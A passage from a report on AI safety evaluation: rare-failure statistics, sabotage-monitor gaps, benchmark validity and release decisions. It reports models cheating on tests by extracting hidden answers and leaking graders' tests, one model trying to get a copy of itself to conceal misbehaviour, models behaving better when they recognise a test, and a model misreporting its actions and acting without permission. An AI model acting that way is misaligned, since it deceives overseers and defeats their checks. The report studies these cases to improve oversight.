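
(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% after 3,000 trials without a failure, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses.

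| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last column is an upper limit, not a forecast. The true rate might be zero, but the developer can't claim that from the test alone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a clean result puts an upper limit on the risk only when combined with an estimate of how much harm a failure would do.

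This matters most when a developer reports an average. Suppose an old model makes a $10 mistake in 2% of uses and never does anything worse, so its expected cost is 20 cents per use. A new model makes the same mistake in only 1% of uses, but once in 100,000 uses it destroys something worth $1 million. Its expected cost is $10.10 per use, about 50 times as high. A test of 3,000 trials would have a 97% chance of missing the severe failure, and would then most likely show that the failure rate had halved. The score would leave out the severe failure because the test never observed it, whereas in the earlier case the combined score included the bad result but many good ones diluted it.

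The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. If a developer runs 100 tasks 30 times each, and each task either always triggers the failure or never does, the 3,000 trials count as only 100 independent trials. The highest plausible failure rate is then 3%.

Developers can also spoil the calculation by fixing each failure they find and restarting the count. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If none of the fixes works, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten counts reaches 3,000. A developer who keeps restarting will eventually get a clean run even though the model is no safer.

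*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance that the next use of a system will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The developer can recalculate the limit after every trial and stop testing at any time, and the limit remains valid. The older Good–Turing estimate of this chance divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. If six kinds have each appeared once in 3,000 trials, the estimate is 0.2%. On records of real coding sessions, the new method gave a tighter limit than one from the Good–Turing estimate.

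The guarantee holds only if the developer draws its test tasks at random from the tasks the model will receive after release, or knows how the two differ. Past requests may be close enough to what ordinary customers will ask in future, but attackers look for the requests most likely to cause a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks and changed conditions can make catastrophic failures far more common than in testing.

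An attacker can also get a harmful answer by repeating a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without using any jailbreak. When they took only the most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so repeated sampling revealed a difference between the two models that the usual test had missed.

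An automated judge marked the answers, and its mistakes add up too. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. This judge's error rate was probably lower, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, but the highest figures may be somewhat inflated.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate is one in 10,000. The method needs 10 to 20 times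 fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. But it works for only one request at a time, and they found that even innocent rewording can change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

### Tracking the gap

A developer can avoid some of these problems by reporting safety relative to capability. Ren and colleagues argue for measuring how much safety improves beyond what comes with greater capability. Plotting the strength of each safeguard against the capability it must contain, and tracking the gap, would be more useful for warning of a shortfall.

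The first section defines this gap as safeguard strength minus capability (S − C), but the two are on different scales. The developer could put them on one scale by testing a safeguard against models of increasing capability and recording the highest capability at which the safeguard still works well enough.

Suppose a company has a monitor that must catch at least 98% of attempts by the company's own models to sabotage its work. At the end of the year, the company tests the January and July versions of the monitor against four models instructed to attempt sabotage. The table gives invented capability levels on the ECI.

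| | January monitor | July monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, model at 140 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Caught, model at 145 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Caught, model at 150 | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Caught, model at 155 | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| Highest level with 98% caught (S) | 147.5 | 152.5 |
| Strongest model in use at the time (C) | 143 | 150 |
| Gap (S − C) | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The July monitor is better against every model, but the model in use improved faster than the monitor. Against the model in use, the share of missed attempts rose from about 0.8% to 1.5%. At this rate, the gap would be gone seven and a half months after July. If the company always tested against the model at 140, it could still report that missed attempts had fallen fivefold.

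The company could calculate all this only in hindsight, because in January its strongest model scored 143 and it had none at 150 or 155 to test the monitor against. It would have needed a stand-in for a stronger model, such as its current model with many more attempts, a full description of the monitor, and help from skilled people. Nobody knows how many points of capability these advantages add. The company could find out by repeating the old tests with stronger models once they exist, then correct its next estimate.

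The required catch rate of 98% also has to rise as use grows. If the number of sabotage attempts rose tenfold with use and the company wanted no more of them to succeed than before, the monitor would have to catch 99.8%. The July monitor catches that share only up to a capability of about 141, so the gap would go from 2.5 points to about −9 without any change in the model or the monitor. The higher rate is also harder to prove. By the rule of three, proving 98% takes about 150 attempts without a miss, and proving 99.8% takes about 1,500. Even a monitor that caught 99.9% would have only a 22% chance of passing the longer test.

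The ECI is probably the wrong scale for this purpose because it is a general score. A measure of how well a model can hide sabotage would be better, provided the model uses its full ability in tests, which some models may not do. Each danger needs its own scale and gap, and a company shouldn't average the gaps. It may have good reasons not to publish them, since a small gap would show attackers where to try.

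Simulated attacks on networks and monitoring for sabotage are the best places to start, because testers can repeat both many times on a series of models. Biology is much harder because the safeguard has to stop a person working with a model, and a single trial of what such people can do took more than a year.

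## Checking that the indicators still measure what they should

A company can track the gap between its safeguards and its models for several years only if its tests keep working. Many AI tests stop working sooner, often without any obvious change in the scores. The table lists checks a developer can make.

| Check | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Few tasks still separate the newest models | Start building harder tests before the old ones run out |
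| Faulty tests | Strong models keep failing the same questions | Have experts re-mark a sample of failures and passes |
| Cheating | The result depends on how testers score rule-breaking | Repair the tasks and run them again |
| Evaluation awareness | The model behaves better when it recognises a test | Compare test results with monitored real use |
| Elicitation | Better tools or a bigger budget still raise the score | Treat the score as a lower limit |
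| Changes of method | Old and new values come from different calculations | Recalculate the old values and the thresholds |
| Training to the test | Scores rise on familiar tests but not on held-back ones | Use held-back tests and outside evaluators |
| Match with real work | Test scores rise much faster than success at real tasks | Track both |
| Missing results | Skipping a test improves the combined score | Report a range |

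### Saturation

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, depends on having some tasks that the best models fail. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

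But only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger set as "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart in May, it also added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The problem has continued, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

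A developer can estimate when to start building a benchmark's replacement. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and models gain 14 ECI points a year, the best score takes about 19 months to rise from 50% to 90%. If the replacement takes a year to build, work should start when the best score reaches about 69%, so that the new test is ready by the time the score reaches 90%.

Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate. METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had to estimate the rest.

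A very hard test, like a very easy one, can fail to separate models. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional work in 11 fields on which the best model scores only 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance. Those two fields can show a future breakthrough, but for now they hardly distinguish one model from another.

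### Faulty tests

A low score can also mean that the test is flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had test cases that rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly, but in its own way, could therefore score as low as 84%. A model that remembered the published solutions would do better, and OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect recall of those solutions rather than programming ability.

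The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the rest of the benchmark because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty. Concentrating on problems that models fail is efficient, but it mostly finds errors that make models look weaker than they are. Testers should also check a sample of passes, since a marking program with lax criteria may accept wrong answers. After repairing or removing a faulty question, they need to rescore every model, including the old ones.

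### Cheating

A model can also pass a task without doing it. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it.

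METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under different scoring rules. The last column compares the estimates with the 40-hour critical threshold from the example in the thresholds section.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
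| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Whether the estimate crosses the threshold depends only on the scoring rule, which also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, whereas the other estimates would put it well ahead of both. An alert threshold of 8 hours, also from the earlier example, is less sensitive to the scoring rule because all three estimates exceed it.

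A smaller example shows why none of the rules is clearly right. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, succeeding honestly in three, failing honestly in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 30% figure is too low if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. The 50% figure is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. The 70% figure is usually the worst measure of the intended skill, though in a test of hacking, breaking into the marking system may be good evidence of the danger.

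METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of its three estimates robust. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. This was sensible given the evidence available, but the trend is weak reassurance about a new model because one purpose of testing is to find out when a model departs from it.

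The best remedy is to fix the loophole and repeat the task. Until then, a developer should publish the result under each scoring rule and report the cheating rate separately as a measure of the model's tendencies. Readers should interpret that rate carefully, because METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect it. Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also break rules. In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts.

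### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may follow the rules more carefully than it would in real use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained the o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited this reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if the edits made it more aware of being tested, and more if they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

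Newer models still show this awareness. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

A safety score can improve just because the model recognises more of its tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of the runs that it recognises as tests and 5% of all other runs. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 4.1%. If the next version recognises 60%, the measured rate falls to 2.3%, although users would see no difference.

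Reporting the two kinds of run separately would expose that change, but only if testers can tell them apart. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and the runs in which it mentions a test may be the least realistic ones. Developers can make tests more like ordinary work and compare the results with what their monitoring finds in real use.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed far less of it, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. The reasoning is sound, but the indicator is hard to interpret if both a rise and a large fall are reasons for concern. A developer would need evidence from inside the company, such as monitoring records, to tell what a fall means.

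### Elicitation

Testers always measure a model together with software, often called a harness, that manages its information and lets it act. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The neutral harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score would matter more for a dangerous capability, because an attacker would use whatever software worked best.

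Weak elicitation delays an alarm. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months and testers elicit only half of a model's true horizon. An alarm meant to give nine months of warning would then give five. If the model crossed the alert threshold just after a quarterly round of tests, the developer in the earlier example could have only two months of warning instead of the six it needs.

METR first tries out tools on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model on a larger, separate set. Keeping the sets separate matters because testers could inflate the score by adjusting their tools to the final tasks. After the runs, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. A developer can also raise the budget in steps. If the last increase still improved the score, the result is a lower limit on the model's ability, and the alert threshold needs a wider margin.

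Safety filters can also hide a capability, because a blocked answer looks like a failed one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version it called "railfree".

### Changes of method

A score can also move because someone changed the calculation. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its time horizons, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. METR (2026) explains the cause. The expected success rate on a task follows the same S-curve as in the ECI:

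p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. The old calculation had a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow.

For a strong model, a shallower curve gives a longer horizon. If a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at 8 hours when β is 1 and at about 14.5 hours when β is 0.7. There are few tasks of that length to show which value is right, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

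Other defensible choices move the result even more, as METR's calculations for Claude Opus 4.6 show.

| Change to the calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None (after the correction) | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

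Only the first two would trigger an 8-hour alarm. The second row is especially odd because it gives the model extra successes, yet the model's horizon falls. This happens because failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, and removing them made it steeper. METR stresses that its adjustment for human times is very uncertain, and reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside the wide confidence intervals it publishes.

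*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts lengthens the estimated horizons by 28 to 47%, but changes their doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Using METR's larger set of tasks had a bigger effect on the doubling time since 2024, shortening it from 109 days to 89. A threshold stated in hours depends on the individual horizon values, which are less robust than the trend.

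After any correction, as after a change of weights, a developer has to recalculate its old results. Suppose last year's model scored 10 hours under the old method and would score 8 under the new one, while this year's model scores 12 under the new method. Comparing 12 with 10 suggests a gain of 20%, but the real gain is 50%. A threshold based on last year's model would have to change too. To recalculate old scores, the developer needs the original results of each run. Multiplying every old score by 0.8 wouldn't work, because METR's correction had less effect on earlier models.

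### When a score becomes a target

Once a model's release depends on a score, the team training it has a reason to raise the score in any way it can. Even an honest team can end up with an inflated score. Suppose a team has ten equally safe checkpoints and a safety test with a standard error of 2 points. If it picks the checkpoint with the best result, that result will be about 3 points too high on average. A second test, not used to choose the checkpoint, would remove the bias.

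Training directly on a warning signal can make it unreliable. METR praised OpenAI for not penalising bad intentions in GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide them. A model can also learn to please its grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, even where the user wants something else. This is one commentator's impression, but a developer that uses AI graders for both training and safety tests should take the possibility seriously.

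The usual defence against training on the test is to keep some tasks private. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and most models do about as well when these are excluded. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few public tasks in AI research. This looks like training on the test, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and the model also does well on similar work elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop is due to the small number of tasks. A gap between public and private results is a reason to investigate, but isn't enough to show that a model was trained on the test. Private tests also become less reliable with repeated use, since a team that sees its score after every change can gradually fit the model to a test it has never read.

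Outside evaluators have less reason than AI companies to want a good result, but the companies control much of their access. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days to test it on five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that this review didn't change METR's conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

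METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's capability index, a more worrying conclusion than Anthropic's own in April. An evaluator should at least be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion and to reveal where a company has removed evidence, as METR was here.

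### Comparing tests with real work

A developer can also check its tests against what models achieve in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

Naam compares such data with benchmark projections in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that the benchmark projections are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own staff may do the same work much faster. The projections also come from general capability scores, not from direct measurements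 of the models.

Naam's finding that the gap is growing is the more important warning, because a fixed conversion can't correct for that. Even so, poor performance on messy research is only limited reassurance about misuse, because attackers, unlike researchers, can choose tasks that suit the model.

### Missing and invalid results

Many of these checks lead a developer to discard a result, so any combined score is missing a component. Leaving out results can change which model ranks first, as the GDPx benchmark shows. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the full benchmark with 12%, and GPT-6 Astra is third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the test, thinks that safety filters lowered both scores. Astra comes first if the three fields where the filters intervened, cybersecurity, biology and alignment, are excluded.

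Neither ranking would be much use for a safety alarm, because the full score counts a blocked answer as a lack of ability and the shorter one leaves out some of the fields where ability is most dangerous.

A better method is to calculate the score twice, once with the lowest value the missing result could have and once with the highest. Suppose a developer averages five safety tests, each scored out of 100, and requires an average of at least 80. Four tests give 90, 85, 85 and 80, and the fifth is invalid.

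| Treatment of the fifth test | Combined score | Meets the requirement of 80? |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a perfect pass | 88 | Yes |
| Leave it out | 85 | Yes |
| Count it as a complete failure | 68 | No |
| Treat it as unknown | 68 to 88 | Not established |
| Limit it to 55–85 from earlier results | 79 to 85 | Not established |

The last row is useful only if the developer has good reason to think the new model resembles the old one. Otherwise the developer should report the wider range. If managers want a narrower range, they can pay for another test.

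Leaving a missing test out of the average also rewards a developer for not running it. A developer who expects a score of 40 can keep the average at 85 by skipping the test, while reporting that score would lower the average to 76. With the range, a developer who skips the test can show that the model meets the requirement only if it would do so even with the worst possible result on that test.

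## From a crossed threshold to a decision

If a model has a combined score of 68 to 88 and the requirement is 80, managers still have to decide whether to release it, often with a launch date approaching. The developer can make that decision easier and harder to distort by settling in advance who will see the result, how soon, what they must do, and who may overrule the rule.

### What to settle in advance

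Slow reporting uses up the fixed amount of time that an alert threshold gives a developer to respond. Suppose a developer needs 26 weeks to build stronger safeguards and has set its alert threshold to allow exactly that long. If the testers take three weeks to write up a result and the responsible committee meets every 13 weeks, the decision could come 16 weeks after the test, leaving only 10 weeks to build the safeguards. Requiring testers to report any crossing within two days to a named person who can call a meeting would avoid most of the delay and take very little effort.

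The rule also needs a default for when nobody responds. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that a training run should pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. This default is a good protection against the "management paralysis" that Roedler and colleagues feared.

Deciding who can overrule safety reviewers is harder. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine companies, reviewers recommend ending leadership's power to override the group. They also found it unclear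 which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement.

If leaders could not overrule the advisers, nobody could correct them when they were wrong. A milder rule would let leaders overrule the advisers only in writing, with reasons and a copy to the board.

OpenAI's September proposal would instead have several senior people review the evidence for training runs, each with a veto. Suppose each of three reviewers would stop an unsafe run 60% of the time and a safe run 10% of the time. If they judge independently, together they will stop 94% of unsafe runs and 27% of safe ones. But colleagues at one company read the same documents and face the same deadlines, so they will tend to make the same mistakes and will stop fewer than 94% of unsafe runs.

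### Test again, strengthen, delay or halt

A developer whose model crosses a threshold can run further tests, strengthen its safeguards, delay the next stage or halt the work. Published frameworks are most definite about safeguards and least definite about halting. The table draws on the companies' wording and the index's criticisms.

| Developer | Response to a crossing | Criticism in the index |
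|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: safeguards before release, and security controls during development. Critical: further safeguards during development | Leaders can overrule the safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | Measures to reduce the risk | Unclear who can halt a deployment |
| Anthropic | Safeguards listed beside each threshold | Weaker pause pledge since February 2026 |
| Meta | Stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk (wording of December 2025) | Pause pledge since weakened or dropped |
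| xAI | Thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" | No procedure links a crossing to a release decision |

In its December 2025 comparison of twelve companies, METR found that nine policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Six companies had both, and Cohere had neither. A company that halts only deployment may still let its own staff use the model.

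Anthropic's policy was among the six, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now makes no promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one. That could well be true, and an unconditional pledge would not be worth much if the company would break it under pressure.

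But a pledge to pause that depends on having a significant lead can bind at most one company at a time. It binds none of them when the leading companies are close together, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. In Epoch AI's September data, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were too close to tell which was ahead, so on that evidence neither company would have had to pause.

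According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some companies have cited their competitors' actions as a reason. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are better than a general appeal to competition because outsiders can check at least some of them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything lasting.

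Companies have nevertheless stopped work without a firm promise to do so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) in August 2026. The company also held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence about the model's behaviour. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. A company may therefore pause even if its pledge is weak, but a weak pledge makes the decision hard for outsiders to predict.

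### Requiring a safety case

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Industries where a failure can kill people have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines how to apply them to AI.

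A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Once the model crosses a capability threshold, the first argument fails. The developer then needs good evidence about its safeguards or the model's tendencies, so it should start collecting that evidence well before the model reaches the threshold.

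Requiring a safety case also changes what happens when evidence is missing. An ordinary threshold rule lets training continue until a test result crosses the threshold, even if nobody runs the test. OpenAI's proposal would stop training until someone had made the case for continuing. This resembles the "cannot be ruled out" standard, applied to a training run instead of a test result.

How much protection this gives depends on the standard of proof, which OpenAI has not fixed. It calls safety cases an aspiration and is still writing the framework for them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticized the sections on safeguards for not specifying a level of assurance, which left the company committed to little. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the new proposal would be enough but thinks it would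 be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full. The developer may also persuade itself, since it both writes the argument and judges it. Asking a separate team to write the strongest case against continuing would help.

In November, OpenAI extended the idea to the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with a lower value meaning better prediction.

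Perplexity would be a poor warning sign by itself. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. Comparison is hard partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 1 in 16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. To set a common limit, laboratories would need to test their models on the same text and correct for such differences, and outsiders would need to check the results. At present, outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has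 published.

### Fixed rules and judgement

A fixed rule commits a company before it sees the results, and it also lets employees, customers and regulators check whether the company has kept its word. Most of the frameworks examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) were too loosely worded to allow this check on important actions such as pausing, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Some companies had also revised their commitments without publishing a list of the changes and the reasons for them, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company was correcting a commitment or backing away from it.

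However, fixed rules become outdated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached critical thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Tests can also give wrong results, as the previous section showed, so a company that followed its rule exactly might halt because of a faulty answer key or continue because a model had cheated.

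Judgement can also catch problems that no threshold covers. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern capabilities, so they do not cover tendencies like these. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal product decision, since the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if a model were dangerous to others but very good for its customers.

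It is probably better for a crossed threshold to stop the next stage automatically. Named people could lift the stop in exceptional cases if they gave written reasons, such as a fault in the test, and set a date to repeat it. A determined company could still continue, but it would have to create a record of its decision. If work instead continued unless somebody decided to stop it, whoever wanted a delay would have to make the case for holding back a product that hundreds of colleagues were waiting to release.

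### What decision-makers need to see

Even good rules fail if the people applying them see only a summary. The table is an example of a single page a developer could give its leaders. The model and figures are imaginary, and the forecasts assume last quarter's change continues.

| Measure | Threshold | Last quarter | Now (95% interval) | Margin now | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology requests answered | At most 1% | 0.9% | 0.6% (0.3–1.1%) | 0.4 points | 0.3% |
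| Time a skilled attacker needs to get past the filters | At least 40 hours | 62 hours | 44 hours (30–60) | 4 hours | 26 hours |
| Steps completed in a simulated network attack | At most 12 | 6 | 10 (8–13) | 2 steps | 14 |
| Sabotage attempts the monitor misses | At most 2% | 4% | 3% (1.5–5%) | −1 point | 2% |
| Combined score (average) | None | 0.88 | 0.92 | | 0.88 |
| Worst score | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | | 0.65 |

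The last two rows use Garvey and Cho's scoring, in which a measure that meets its threshold scores 1. Both scores have improved since last quarter because the monitor misses fewer sabotage attempts. A manager who saw only these scores would conclude that the model was getting safer.

The other columns show that the filters and the network test both meet their thresholds now but, on current trends, will miss them next quarter. The filters are the more urgent of the two, since the attacker's time is only 4 hours above the limit and its interval extends well below it. The right response might be to repeat the filter test within days and begin work on stronger filters in the meantime. The monitor already misses its threshold, and its expected recovery next quarter is no reason to waive the rule now.

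The page should also list what nobody measured. For this model, the list might include the effect of a larger computing budget on the network test, the results of any trial with human participants, and the model's behaviour when it doesn't recognise a test. Each entry should show whether the developer skipped the test, ran out of time or has no way of doing it. Leaders might reasonably accept the lack of a method for a while, but a skipped test or a shortage of time is a reason to delay.

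### Sharing early signs

Governments may need a warning as well as a developer's leaders. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that companies tell governments about early signs long before a model reaches a critical threshold. A precursory capability is a component skill that a model needs in order to perform some more dangerous action. In a network attack, for example, a model must be able to find a way into the first computer before it can take over the rest.

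Apollo Research arranges these skills in zones, from basic abilities to those just short of a "red line", the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. When developers first identified a skill, they would report it, before deployment, to government AI safety institutes or similar bodies, such as the EU's AI Office. These bodies would protect information about skills closer to the red line more strictly, and could classify it if necessary. They would also alert one another when a model reached a new zone, if the recipient's security was good enough.

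A company could use the same zones as finer triggers within its framework. Reaching an early zone might require only more frequent tests, while reaching a later one might require stronger security. Apollo Research suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should seek agreement among developers on what the zones are before formal standards organisations take over.

The scheme depends on finding skills that are necessary, which is difficult when an attacker has several routes to the same goal. A basic skill, such as writing working code, gives the longest warning, but nearly every new model has it, so reports about it would soon become routine. Skills that appear later are more informative but give less warning. Sharing also achieves little unless the institute that receives a report can act on it, for example by testing the model itself or asking for a delay.

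Current legal duties are less ambitious. In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which obliges it to give its safety framework to the AI Office. According to the text that METR reproduces, the framework must define measurable tiers for each risk, based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. That last condition is sensible because it ensures that developers always have a further threshold to watch for.

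California's law SB 53 lets large developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to publish a framework describing how they define and assess those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to act at a stated test score than a promise to act when risk becomes "severe".

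SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both deadlines start from an incident, so a worrying test result alone doesn't trigger them. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities whenever a model crosses a risk threshold.

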